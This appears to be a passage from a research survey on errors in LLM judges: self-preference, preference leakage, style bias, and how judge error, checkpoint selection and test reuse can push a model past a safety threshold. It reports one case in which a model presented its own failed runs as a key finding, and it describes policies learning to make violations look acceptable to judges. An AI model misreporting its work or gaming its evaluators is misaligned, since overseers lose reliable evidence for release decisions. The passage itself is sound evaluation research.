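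Part of the measured bias of 1.22 is an artefact of ranking. A judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the other seven down, which lowers the average rank those answers receive from outsiders. If all eight judges behave alike, this accounts for about an eighth of the bias. Noise may also explain some of the results for the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked near the bottom. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, which would look like favouritism. But noise can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers ranked near the middle.

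The bias can also affect how models judge content. A model that recommends a certain drug as the right treatment will also give high marks to answers that recommend it. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so the study can't show whether the models or their competitors ranked the answers more accurately.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the earlier evidence for self-preference reflects uncertainty. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. To account for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted as self-preference only the degree to which the judge favored its own wrong answer more than the other model's.

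When applied to four earlier studies, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. For example, Qwen2.5 7B had given its own wrong answers on a reading test 30.0% of the vote, 6.5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. But on AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. These models are older than those in the medical study, so the two results don't directly conflict.

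Yang, Hu and colleagues compared responses of roughly equal quality and found that judges' capability was often unrelated to how much they favored their own responses, or that more capable judges favored them more. Having judges compare one aspect of quality at a time reduced this bias by 31.5% on average. However, the study relied on two other language models to decide which responses were equal in quality.

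The research group Epoch AI used a human standard instead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that can't detect the flaws in its work may overrate it, whether or not it prefers its own style. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding. A developer who relied on the model to grade that experiment might well have got too high a score.

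### When the judge and the training signal are related

A judge can share errors with the training reward for several reasons. Both may have learned from the same preference data, in which longer answers or answers that agreed with the user tended to be preferred. Both may come from the same model family, with similar training and tendencies. Or the developer may use one model for both purposes, as in *MatrixReward*.

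Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether AI judges prefer models trained on their own answers. They had three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small "student" model to imitate each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other. If the judges were impartial, a student's win rate wouldn't depend on whether its own teacher was the judge.

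For two students, the leakage score is the average of

(win rate from own teacher − mean win rate) / mean win rate

where the mean is taken over the two teachers. If a student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other does, the mean is 50% and the score is 24%. That is about what Li and colleagues found for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, which had a score of 23.6%. The effect wasn't universal, since students of GPT-4o and Llama had a score of −0.1%.

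The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

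Using a different model from the same series therefore reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that assess text about images and found that in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge preferred the other model's output. Chance alone would give about six, so this is weak evidence for a family effect.

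Judges did little better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to recognise their own students' answers. But the answers carried traces of the teacher, because a small classifier could tell, 82.4% of the time, which of three teachers had trained a student. Judges seem to respond to tone and rhythm more than to vocabulary. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, while changing individual words and phrases cut it only to 11.2%.

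Li and colleagues also tested training on a model's preferences, which is closer to what a reward model does than imitating the model's answers. They had each judge choose between pairs of responses, then trained students on those choices with direct preference optimisation. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to a win rate of about 53% from the related judge and 47% from the other.

This figure is the most relevant one for a developer who uses the same judge for training and pre-release evaluation, and it is reassuringly small. But the students learned from a fixed set of comparisons. A policy trained for hundreds of steps against a judge's scores has many more chances to learn to produce what that judge overrates, as the medical policy did with its weak checker. The experiment also used one small model and judges from 2024.

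### Correcting scores for length and style

In 2024, two popular leaderboards tried to remove proxy features from the final score statistically, without changing the judge. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois and colleagues replaced the raw win rate with a length-controlled one. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts in which the log-odds that the model wins are

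θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γ

The first term, θ, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical size of such differences, and φ is the effect of length on the verdict. Because tanh levels off, increasing an already large length difference has little further effect. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction and ψ is how much difficulty affects this model relative to the baseline.

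The corrected score is the average predicted win probability over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero and the other terms kept as fitted. Suppose a model has no general advantage, its answers are always longer by s, and φ is 0.8. If we ignore difficulty, its raw win rate is 65%, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes, so its problem was human taste rather than a judge's. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The group added style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking:

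P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is the difference between the two responses in a feature such as length or the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each β is the effect of that feature across all votes. The regression estimates these effects and the models' strengths together. Ranking the models by r alone, as though the two responses in every pair had the same style, changed their order noticeably.

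Both methods remove only the features on their lists. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The methods may also remove credit for useful detail, as a length penalty on rewards may. LMArena acknowledges that sentiment poses a similar problem, because its analysis is observational and better answers may also tend to have a more positive tone.

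Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* noted that GPT-4o-mini used a distinctive style full of lists, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. Refusals are usually short, so when they lose, the regression may attribute part of the loss to their length.

These corrections also can't restore information the judge never used. If a judge overlooks a false claim in a confident answer, correcting for length won't reveal it. Answers with no relevant content once scored highly on benchmarks of this kind. In a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, cited by Ansari and colleagues, judges still gave high scores to long medical answers paired with unrelated questions.

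Recent evaluations rely more on detailed rubrics, panels of judges and checks against human labels. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, combines scores from three leading models, weighted to match human annotations. A check for self-preference found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own families, and comparisons between models stayed stable whichever judge did the grading. The medical study found much larger effects, perhaps because its judges ranked whole answers against each other instead of deciding whether each one had failed.

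Human labels remain the best check on errors that all the judges share. To make better use of a small number of labels, Unell and colleagues propose drawing 20 random subsets of responses and picking the one on which the judge agrees with other language models about as much as it does on the full set. People then label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to estimate a judge's reliability equally well. It works best when agreement between models reliably predicts agreement with people, which is least certain when the models share a bias.

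## How evaluator error moves a model across a threshold

Whether a model passes a safety ceiling depends on the judge's detection and false-alarm rates as well as on the model's behaviour.

### The measured violation rate

Let θ be the true share of responses that break the rule, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The judge marks a share t of the violations and a share f of the acceptable responses, so its measured rate is

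m = θ·t + (1 − θ)·f

Suppose a release rule allows a violation rate of at most 5%, a model's true rate is 8%, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. (These numbers are illustrative.) Among 10,000 responses, 800 are violations. If the judge detects 90% of them, it flags 720, plus 92 of the 9,200 acceptable responses. The measured rate is 8.1%, so the model correctly fails.

The developer then trains the model further against a similar judge which, like the release judge, gives higher scores to a courteous, confident tone. The model breaks the rule just as often as before, but its violations now look more acceptable, and the release judge detects only half of them. It flags 400 real violations, along with 92 acceptable responses that it mistakes for violations. The measured violation rate is 4.9%, so the model passes.

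A developer who knows that the judge makes mistakes can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

θ = (m − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges. The correction works only with the right values of t and f. If the developer measured them on the old model's responses, it gives 4.4%, which is further from the truth than the raw figure.

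| Rate compared with the 5% ceiling | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, judge detects 90% | 8.1% | Fail |
| Raw rate, judge detects 50% | 4.9% | Pass |
| 4.9% corrected with the old detection rate | 4.4% | Pass |
| 4.9% corrected with the new detection rate | 8.0% | Fail |

The old correction even makes false clearance slightly easier: the model passes once detection falls below about 57%, compared with 51% without the correction. The original judge would mark 5.45% of responses from a model whose true rate was 5%, because its false alarms would outnumber its misses. The correction removes that small margin of safety.

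### Small changes in the false-alarm rate

When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate affects the measured rate much more than the detection rate does. In the example, a one-point change in the false-alarm rate moves the measured rate by 0.92 points, while a one-point change in the detection rate moves it by 0.08. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) derives the same ratio for the bias that wrong assumptions about a judge cause in its method.

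The 1% in the example is optimistic. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested how six current systems screened 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. GPT-6 Astra stopped 79% of the harmful requests and 15% of the benign ones, and the lowest false-alarm rate of the six was 9%. With GPT-6 Astra's rates, the model in the example would have a measured rate of 20%. Even a model that never broke the rule would have a measured rate of 15%, so no model could meet a 5% ceiling without a correction. If the new model's tone lowered false alarms from 15% to 10%, its measured rate would drop by 4.6 points with no change in behaviour. However, these systems judged requests rather than responses, and benign requests in a safety benchmark may be harder to classify than ordinary ones.

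### How far detection can fall

The evidence for a fall from 90% to 50% is indirect. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic using verifiers, programs that check answers, with faults built in. One verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, so its detection rate had fallen almost to zero. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict how much damage a fault would do. However, the researchers chose the faults, and they measured the verifier that supplied the reward. A separate release judge would share only some of that verifier's faults.

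*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that most published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. In one study it cites, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. At those detection rates, the 8% in the example would appear as 6.4% and then 2.3%. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes, so this drop needn't come from optimisation against the verifier. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, but say that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

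A response's style alone can also make a judge miss violations. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) restyled the responses in a set of 300 examples and tested safety judges on them again. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that these changes raised the share of violations a judge missed by up to 24 points. If the judge's detection rate fell by that much, from 90% to 66%, the example model's measured rate would be 6.2%, which still fails. The decision would change only if the effect were larger or the model were closer to the ceiling.

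### The same responses under different instructions

A developer can also change the pass rate by rewording the judge's instructions. Zhang collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and had Claude Sonnet 4-6 judge them with 12 different prompts. The prompts all defined harm the same way but differed in wording, in whether the judge assessed each claim separately, and in whether it was to act as an expert. The last column applies the 5% ceiling from the example to the published rates.

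| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Prompts giving 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 8 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 2 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 1 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 0 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 0 of 12 |

Three of the six models would pass or fail depending on the judge's prompt. Most of the variation came from wording rather than from larger differences in method. The strictest prompts made small changes, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist".

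Much of the disagreement came from copyright, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across prompts. It varied by 4.3 points for chemical and biological harm and not at all for harassment. A ceiling on severe harms is therefore less sensitive to prompt wording than it appears from the table, although 4.3 points is large relative to a ceiling of 5%. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate.

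Zhang also tried three judge models. GLM-5 gave an average harmful rate of 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. But Zhang ran GLM-5 only with the prompt wordings that had been strictest with Sonnet, so the prompts may explain much of the gap.

### Why more test items don't remove the bias

If a judge marks about 5% of 1,000 responses, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Another 1,000 responses from the same model could easily give 4.3% or 5.7%.

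In the example, the weakened judge's measured rate is 4.92% on average. With 1,000 responses, the model would pass a little over half the time. With a million, the standard error would fall to 0.02 points and the model would pass almost every time. Extra responses make false clearance more likely here because the judge misses the same share of violations in each new batch, so a larger sample only brings the result closer to 4.92%.

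Ordinary confidence intervals don't reveal evaluator error, because they cover only sampling error. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, scored answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with a cheap judge and used GPT-5's scores as the truth. Intervals calculated from the raw judge scores should have contained the true value in about 95% of runs, but they contained it in none of the 50 runs.

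### Correcting the rate with human labels

To recover the 8%, the developer has to measure the judge again on the new model's responses. Suppose people label a random sample of 500 and find 40 violations, of which the judge had marked 20. The new detection rate is 50%, and the correction works again. But with only 40 violations, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 8 points. Dividing by t − f, known as Youden's J, magnifies any error. J was 0.89 for the original judge and is 0.49 for the weakened one.

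Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. The developer takes the judge's rate on all the responses and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026, *EnterpriseVal*). The judge marks 4.9% of all the responses and 4.9% of the labelled sample, while people mark 8.0% of the labelled sample, so the estimate is 4.9% − (4.9% − 8.0%) = 8.0%. This estimate has no systematic bias relative to the human labels, however poor the judge is.

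The table gives approximate standard errors for the example, in percentage points, with 500 human labels and 10,000 judge labels.

| Method | Judge detects 90% | Judge detects 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With the weakened judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. The correction is attractive because a developer can reuse t and f for another model without new labels, but that reuse fails in the example.

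*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. In biology, one judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores put it 11.5 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 21.8 points behind, with a 95% interval of 11.7 to 34.1. The other judge, Mistral Large, also judged Gemma 3's answers much less reliably than Qwen's, so the difference isn't explained by the judge and the model being from the same family.

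A shared correction can still mislead when J does not differ significantly between two models. Fiedler found no significant difference in mathematics, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 between 1.0 and 10.6 points behind, even though the two models were almost equally accurate. A version of prediction-powered inference that gives less weight to a poor judge did better in both subjects, though it overstated Gemma 3's lead in biology.

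Landesberg and Narayan propose a cheaper routine. The developer calibrates the judge on one policy, then uses a small trusted sample from each new policy to test whether the calibration still holds. If it doesn't, the developer recalibrates or declines to report an absolute score. In their experiment, the calibration held for three policies and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, though all four answered the same prompts. A subtler change would be harder to catch. In the example, the judge's scores differ from people's by 3.1 points, which is about the standard error of a sample of 50 labels.

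These formulas require a random sample. The label-saving method that Unell and colleagues propose, by design, does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, so a developer shouldn't use its samples here without adjustment.

The formulas also treat human labels as correct, but people make mistakes, and Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make those mistakes more common. If people miss the same well-presented violations as the judge, the corrected rate will also be too low. Labellers therefore need enough time and the means to check what they read.

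### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

With few human labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be implausible. Shen and colleagues limit this problem with constrained maximum likelihood. Their method finds the values of θ, t and f that make all the observed human and judge labels most probable, while keeping t and f within ranges derived from the human labels. In the example, where the judge detected 20 of 40 violations, their default 75% interval would limit the detection rate to roughly 41 to 59%. The range narrows with more human labels.

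In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than the best alternatives that treat all responses alike. A version that fits separate error rates for responses on which the judge is more or less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%. These reductions are useful when an expert's time is expensive, although the models tested were small and old.

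The bounds must also come from the new model's responses. Shen and colleagues prove that if a developer fixes t and f at slightly wrong values, more data will make the estimate look more precise without removing the resulting bias. If the developer kept the old detection rate of 90% and added judge labels, the estimate would move towards 4.4%. They prove this only for fixed values, not for the ranges that the method uses.

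### Deciding on a confidence bound

An unbiased estimate can still fall below the ceiling by chance. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the release rule into a statistical test that limits this risk. They first convert the ceiling, c, into f + (t − f)·c, the rate expected from the judge's labels for a model exactly at the ceiling. They then subtract a margin for sampling error in those labels and for uncertainty about t and f. The model passes only if its measured rate is below this adjusted threshold.

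With the re-measured rates, a true ceiling of 5% corresponds to a judge-measured rate of 3.45%. Given the 500 human and 10,000 judge labels, limiting the risk of false clearance to about 5% requires a margin of 1.0 points, so the cut-off is 2.4%. The example model, at 4.9%, clearly fails. If the 500 human labels came from the old model instead, the cut-off would be 4.5%, and the model would fail narrowly, but only because a small sample needs a wide margin. With ten times as many old labels, the cut-off would rise to 5.0%, and the model would pass slightly more often than not.

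This caution also makes good models more likely to fail. With the weakened judge, a model with a true rate of 3% would fail more often than it passed. According to a condition that Feng and colleagues derive, a developer would be more likely to clear that model with the human labels alone, whereas the original judge would have improved its chances.

Their margin relies on a normal approximation, which becomes unreliable when violations are very rare. Exact binomial bounds are safer, and Pollanen (2026) uses them in *The Price of Correlated Tests* to certify a release rule from labelled data. For example, if careful labellers find no violations in 500 random responses, the exact 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is 0.6%, so the developer can show that the model is below a 5% ceiling without using a judge.

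Ali and colleagues add a middle ground between passing and failing. Before seeing any results, the developer sets an outer threshold, the worst acceptable level, and an inner one at which no extra controls are needed. For a violation rate, these might be 5% and 3%. If the upper end of the confidence interval is below 3%, the model can be released without extra controls. If it is between 3% and 5%, the model can be released with closer review or for a narrower use. An interval of 2.3% to 5.7% contains both thresholds, so the developer should collect more data before deciding. Their sample-size formula gives about 460 graded responses to resolve a gap of two percentage points near 5%.

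The extra data must include human labels. The upper end of an interval around the weakened judge's raw rate would be above 5% with 1,000 responses, but it would be 4.96% with a million, and the rule would treat the model as acceptable with closer review. The developer should also decide in advance how often to look at the results, since repeated tests give a bad model more chances to pass.

Ali and colleagues tried the thresholds in a pilot at a large bank, where two models drafted sections of credit memos. People graded the drafts, and the models' rates of unsupported statements were 1.6% and 3.2%, both well below the inner threshold of 5%. The drafts were also checked for mandatory policy items. One model scored exactly 80% on this measure, which put it in the conditional zone because the inner threshold required more than 80%. The pilot recorded neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals,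 so nobody could tell whether that model had actually missed the threshold.

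## How choosing among candidates and reusing tests weakens a threshold

The corrections for evaluator error apply most directly to a single model, chosen in advance and tested once. In practice, a training run produces many saved versions, called checkpoints. Developers compare them on several tests and use the results to decide what to try next. Picking the checkpoint with the best score favours those that scored well by luck. Requiring several tests adds little protection if the same flawed models pass all of them. Using old results to tune new candidates can fit them to the particular test items.

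### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that each break a rule 6% of the time, and the release ceiling is 5%. The judge makes no mistakes, and the developer tests each checkpoint on its own sample of 1,000 responses. Any one checkpoint has about a 10% chance of a measured rate of 5% or less, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 88%. The lowest of the 20 measured rates averages about 4.6%, below the true rate of 6%, because choosing the lowest result favors samples that contain few violations by chance, as in the best-of-16 calculation.

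Unlike evaluator bias, this problem shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 responses per checkpoint, the chance that any of the 20 checkpoints passes is well under 1%. The chance is also smaller if all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, because they then share some of their sampling error.

The developer can also retest the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts, where its chance of passing is back to 10%. This works only if only one candidate gets a second test. A developer who gives the next checkpoint a fresh test after each failure still has an 88% chance of clearing one of the 20. Alternatively, the developer can divide the permitted risk among the candidates. To keep the total risk of false clearance at 5%, each of the 20 is allowed a 0.25% risk, which makes the safety margin below the ceiling about 70% wider.

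*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much luck inflates the top scores on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks and results for 173 models, two models tied for first place with 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

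To estimate the inflation, they drew about 270 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and ranked the models again. They measured how far the new winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down because a smaller sample is noisier. As a check, they picked a winner using half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. The first half overstated the winner's score by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't remove this inflation, which comes from the limited number of tasks.

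Developers face the same problem when they search over prompts instead of checkpoints. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes freezing a shortlist after the search and evaluating it on test items that the search never used. The developer repeatedly splits these items in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In the paper's experiments, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

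Their weighting is very mild, though. With their settings, a candidate that scores 80% gets a weight of 52.5%, and one that scores 70% gets 47.5%. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and can be well below what a developer would get by deploying the best candidate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Selection does more damage when readers can't see how many candidates there were. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where some companies had tested many anonymous variants and could choose which one to publish. The researchers counted 27 private variants tested by Meta and 10 by Google between January and March 2025, but none by academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the leaderboard,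 and they disclosed this.

The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. On the leaderboard's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores differed. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is a win rate of under 52%.

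A rough calculation supports the smaller figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched comparisons, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the two entries, but the confidence intervals overlapped, and a 17-point gap is not unusual for scores this uncertain.

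The scores of real variants differ by more than luck alone would produce. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that finding the better variant is part of a benchmark's job, and that new votes after release remove the effect of luck. Both points are reasonable if votes measure what the developer cares about. But if voters favour long, well-formatted answers, testing 27 variants helps a company find the one that best suits that preference, and it will keep its high score when similar users vote after release.

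LMArena, since renamed Arena, changed some of its rules. It had already promised to update them after Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference (Willison, 2025). Since September 2025, a model tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score listed before the official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

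Singh and colleagues had asked the leaderboard to go further by publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. The policy still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. The tag deals with luck, but readers still can't tell how many variants a company tried.

### Requiring several tests

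A flawed model that passes one test may fail another. Pollanen calculates how well using several tests screens out flawed models when a training run produces 100 flawed candidates for every good one. In his main example, a flawed candidate passes any given test 30% of the time, and a good one fails it 5% of the time.

With 1,000 flawed candidates and 10 good ones, about 300 flawed candidates and 9.5 good ones pass a single test on average, so only 3% of those that pass are good. If candidates must instead pass eight tests whose errors are independent, a flawed candidate passes them all with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, and a good one with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. On average, 6.6 good candidates and 0.07 flawed ones then pass, so 99% of those that pass are good.

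To represent tests that make the same mistakes, Pollanen gives each candidate a hidden score on each test:

√ρ · θ + √(1 − ρ) · ε

The random number θ is drawn once for each candidate and ε is drawn again for each test, both from a standard normal distribution. A candidate passes a test if its hidden score is above a cut-off, which is set separately for flawed and good candidates to keep their pass rates at 30% and 95%. The correlation ρ sets how much the outcomes depend on θ, which for a flawed candidate measures how hard its flaw is for the whole set of tests to detect. With ρ = 0.5, a flawed candidate whose θ is two standard deviations above average passes each test about 90% of the time and has about a 40% chance of passing all eight.

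The table shows how many tests a developer needs if a model must pass all of them. The second and third columns give that number for two different target shares of good models among those cleared.

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed for 90% | Tests needed for 99% | Good candidates kept at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 66.3% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 13 | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 26 | 43.1% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 74 | 29.6% |
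| 0.4 | 63 | 377 | 17.9% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

Each extra test also gives good candidates another chance to fail. With independent tests, a developer can avoid most of this loss by allowing some failures. Requiring 15 passes out of 20 reaches the 99% target and keeps nearly every good candidate. At a correlation of 0.1, the developer must require 19 out of 20, which keeps 74%. At 0.3, even passing all of 40 tests isn't enough. (Pollanen applies this only to tests that are noisy measures of the same requirement. A model shouldn't be able to make up for failing a mandatory safety check by passing others.)

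These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured in real release processes. They depend heavily on the ratio of flawed to good candidates. If the two were equally common, four independent tests would reach the 99% target. At a correlation of 0.3, fewer than 20 tests would be enough, instead of 74. A developer choosing among minor variations of a sound model therefore has a much easier task than one searching through mostly bad checkpoints.

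### Misjudging the correlation

Pollanen considers a training run with 500 checkpoints, of which 10 are good. The team requires each checkpoint to pass 12 tests with the same error rates as before, and it assumes a correlation of 0.2. If that is right, the team would release an average of 6.2 good checkpoints and 0.4 flawed ones, so 93.7% of the released checkpoints would be good. If the correlation is actually 0.4, the team would release an average of 6.9 good checkpoints and 4.3 flawed ones under the same rule, and the share of good ones would fall to 61.6%. Allowing one failed test at a correlation of 0.2 would raise the expected number of flawed releases less, to 2.3.

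The team can't get this correlation from a public leaderboard. Benchmark scores across a mixed group of models rise and fall together partly because some models are better than others. The team needs the correlation among flawed candidates alone, and measuring it requires knowing which candidates are flawed.

With enough labelled candidates, a developer could skip the model and measure how often the rule clears flawed ones. But in one of Pollanen's examples, proving that a rule chosen from 20 options meets the 99% target would take about 221,000 flawed candidates, even if the rule cleared none of them. No developer is likely to have that many, especially since checkpoints from the same training run don't count as independent examples. With equal numbers of good and flawed candidates and a 90% target, the same formula requires only about 200 flawed candidates, which is conceivable for small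 models.

### How a shared proxy feature links tests

A preference for long, confident answers could produce this kind of correlation. Suppose all eight tests use LLM judges with that preference, and half of the flawed checkpoints have learned to write that way. Those checkpoints pass each test 50% of the time, while the other flawed checkpoints pass 10% of the time. The average is still 30%, so checking the tests one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. But a flawed checkpoint is now about 30 times as likely to pass all eight tests as it would be if the tests' errors were independent. In the example with 1,000 flawed candidates and 10 good ones, the share of cleared models that are good falls from 99% to about 77%.

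Nearly all the flawed checkpoints that pass have the favoured style. A ninth judge with the same preference would pass about half of them. A test with the same average error rate that does not depend on style, such as running code or checking a final answer, would pass only 30%.

Arena's AutoEval scores new models in under an hour, before enough people have voted, using a reward model trained on millions of Arena users' votes. Arena suggests using these scores to shortlist candidates for full testing. For models released after the training data ended, AutoEval's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, which makes it a good early estimate of them. But because both scores are based on Arena users' votes, a developer who shortlists with AutoEval and then requires a high score from live votes has applied nearly the same test twice.

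### Tuning new candidates on old results

Repeatedly tuning a model against the same test set can accumulate lucky gains, whereas choosing among finished candidates can only select for luck already in their scores. Suppose a developer tries 20 small changes that have no real effect, and each shifts the measured score randomly with a standard deviation of half a point. The best single change appears to gain about 0.9 points. If the developer keeps every change that seemed to help, and their effects on this test set add up, the combined version appears to gain about 4 points. The expected gain on fresh test items is zero in both cases.

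Developers can also tune a model to the kind of prompt a test contains. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the leaderboard itself.

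In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed REUSE, a method for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and test each change on the same items. In each round, a language model proposes up to K changes. REUSE compares each new version with the current system and returns only its decision to promote one version or reject them all. The language model can still study scores on separate development data.

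This restriction limits how much the proposer can learn about the test items. With eight candidates, a round has nine possible decisions, while the eight exact scores on 2,000 pass-or-fail items would have about 10²⁶ possible combinations. For any fixed sequence of decisions, the proposer would have suggested the same candidates whatever the test items were, so an ordinary statistical test of those candidates is valid. The developer doesn't know in advance which sequence will occur, so REUSE makes every test strict enough to cover all possible sequences together.

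By round t, after p promotions, there are C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ possible sequences, where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the rounds in which the promotions happened. If α is the total risk of ever promoting a change that isn't an improvement, each comparison gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹]

The extra factor of K accounts for choosing among candidates in the current round, and the terms in t and p keep the total risk below α however long the search runs. With α = 5% and K = 8, a comparison is allotted a risk of about 0.16% in the first round and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100 after three promotions.

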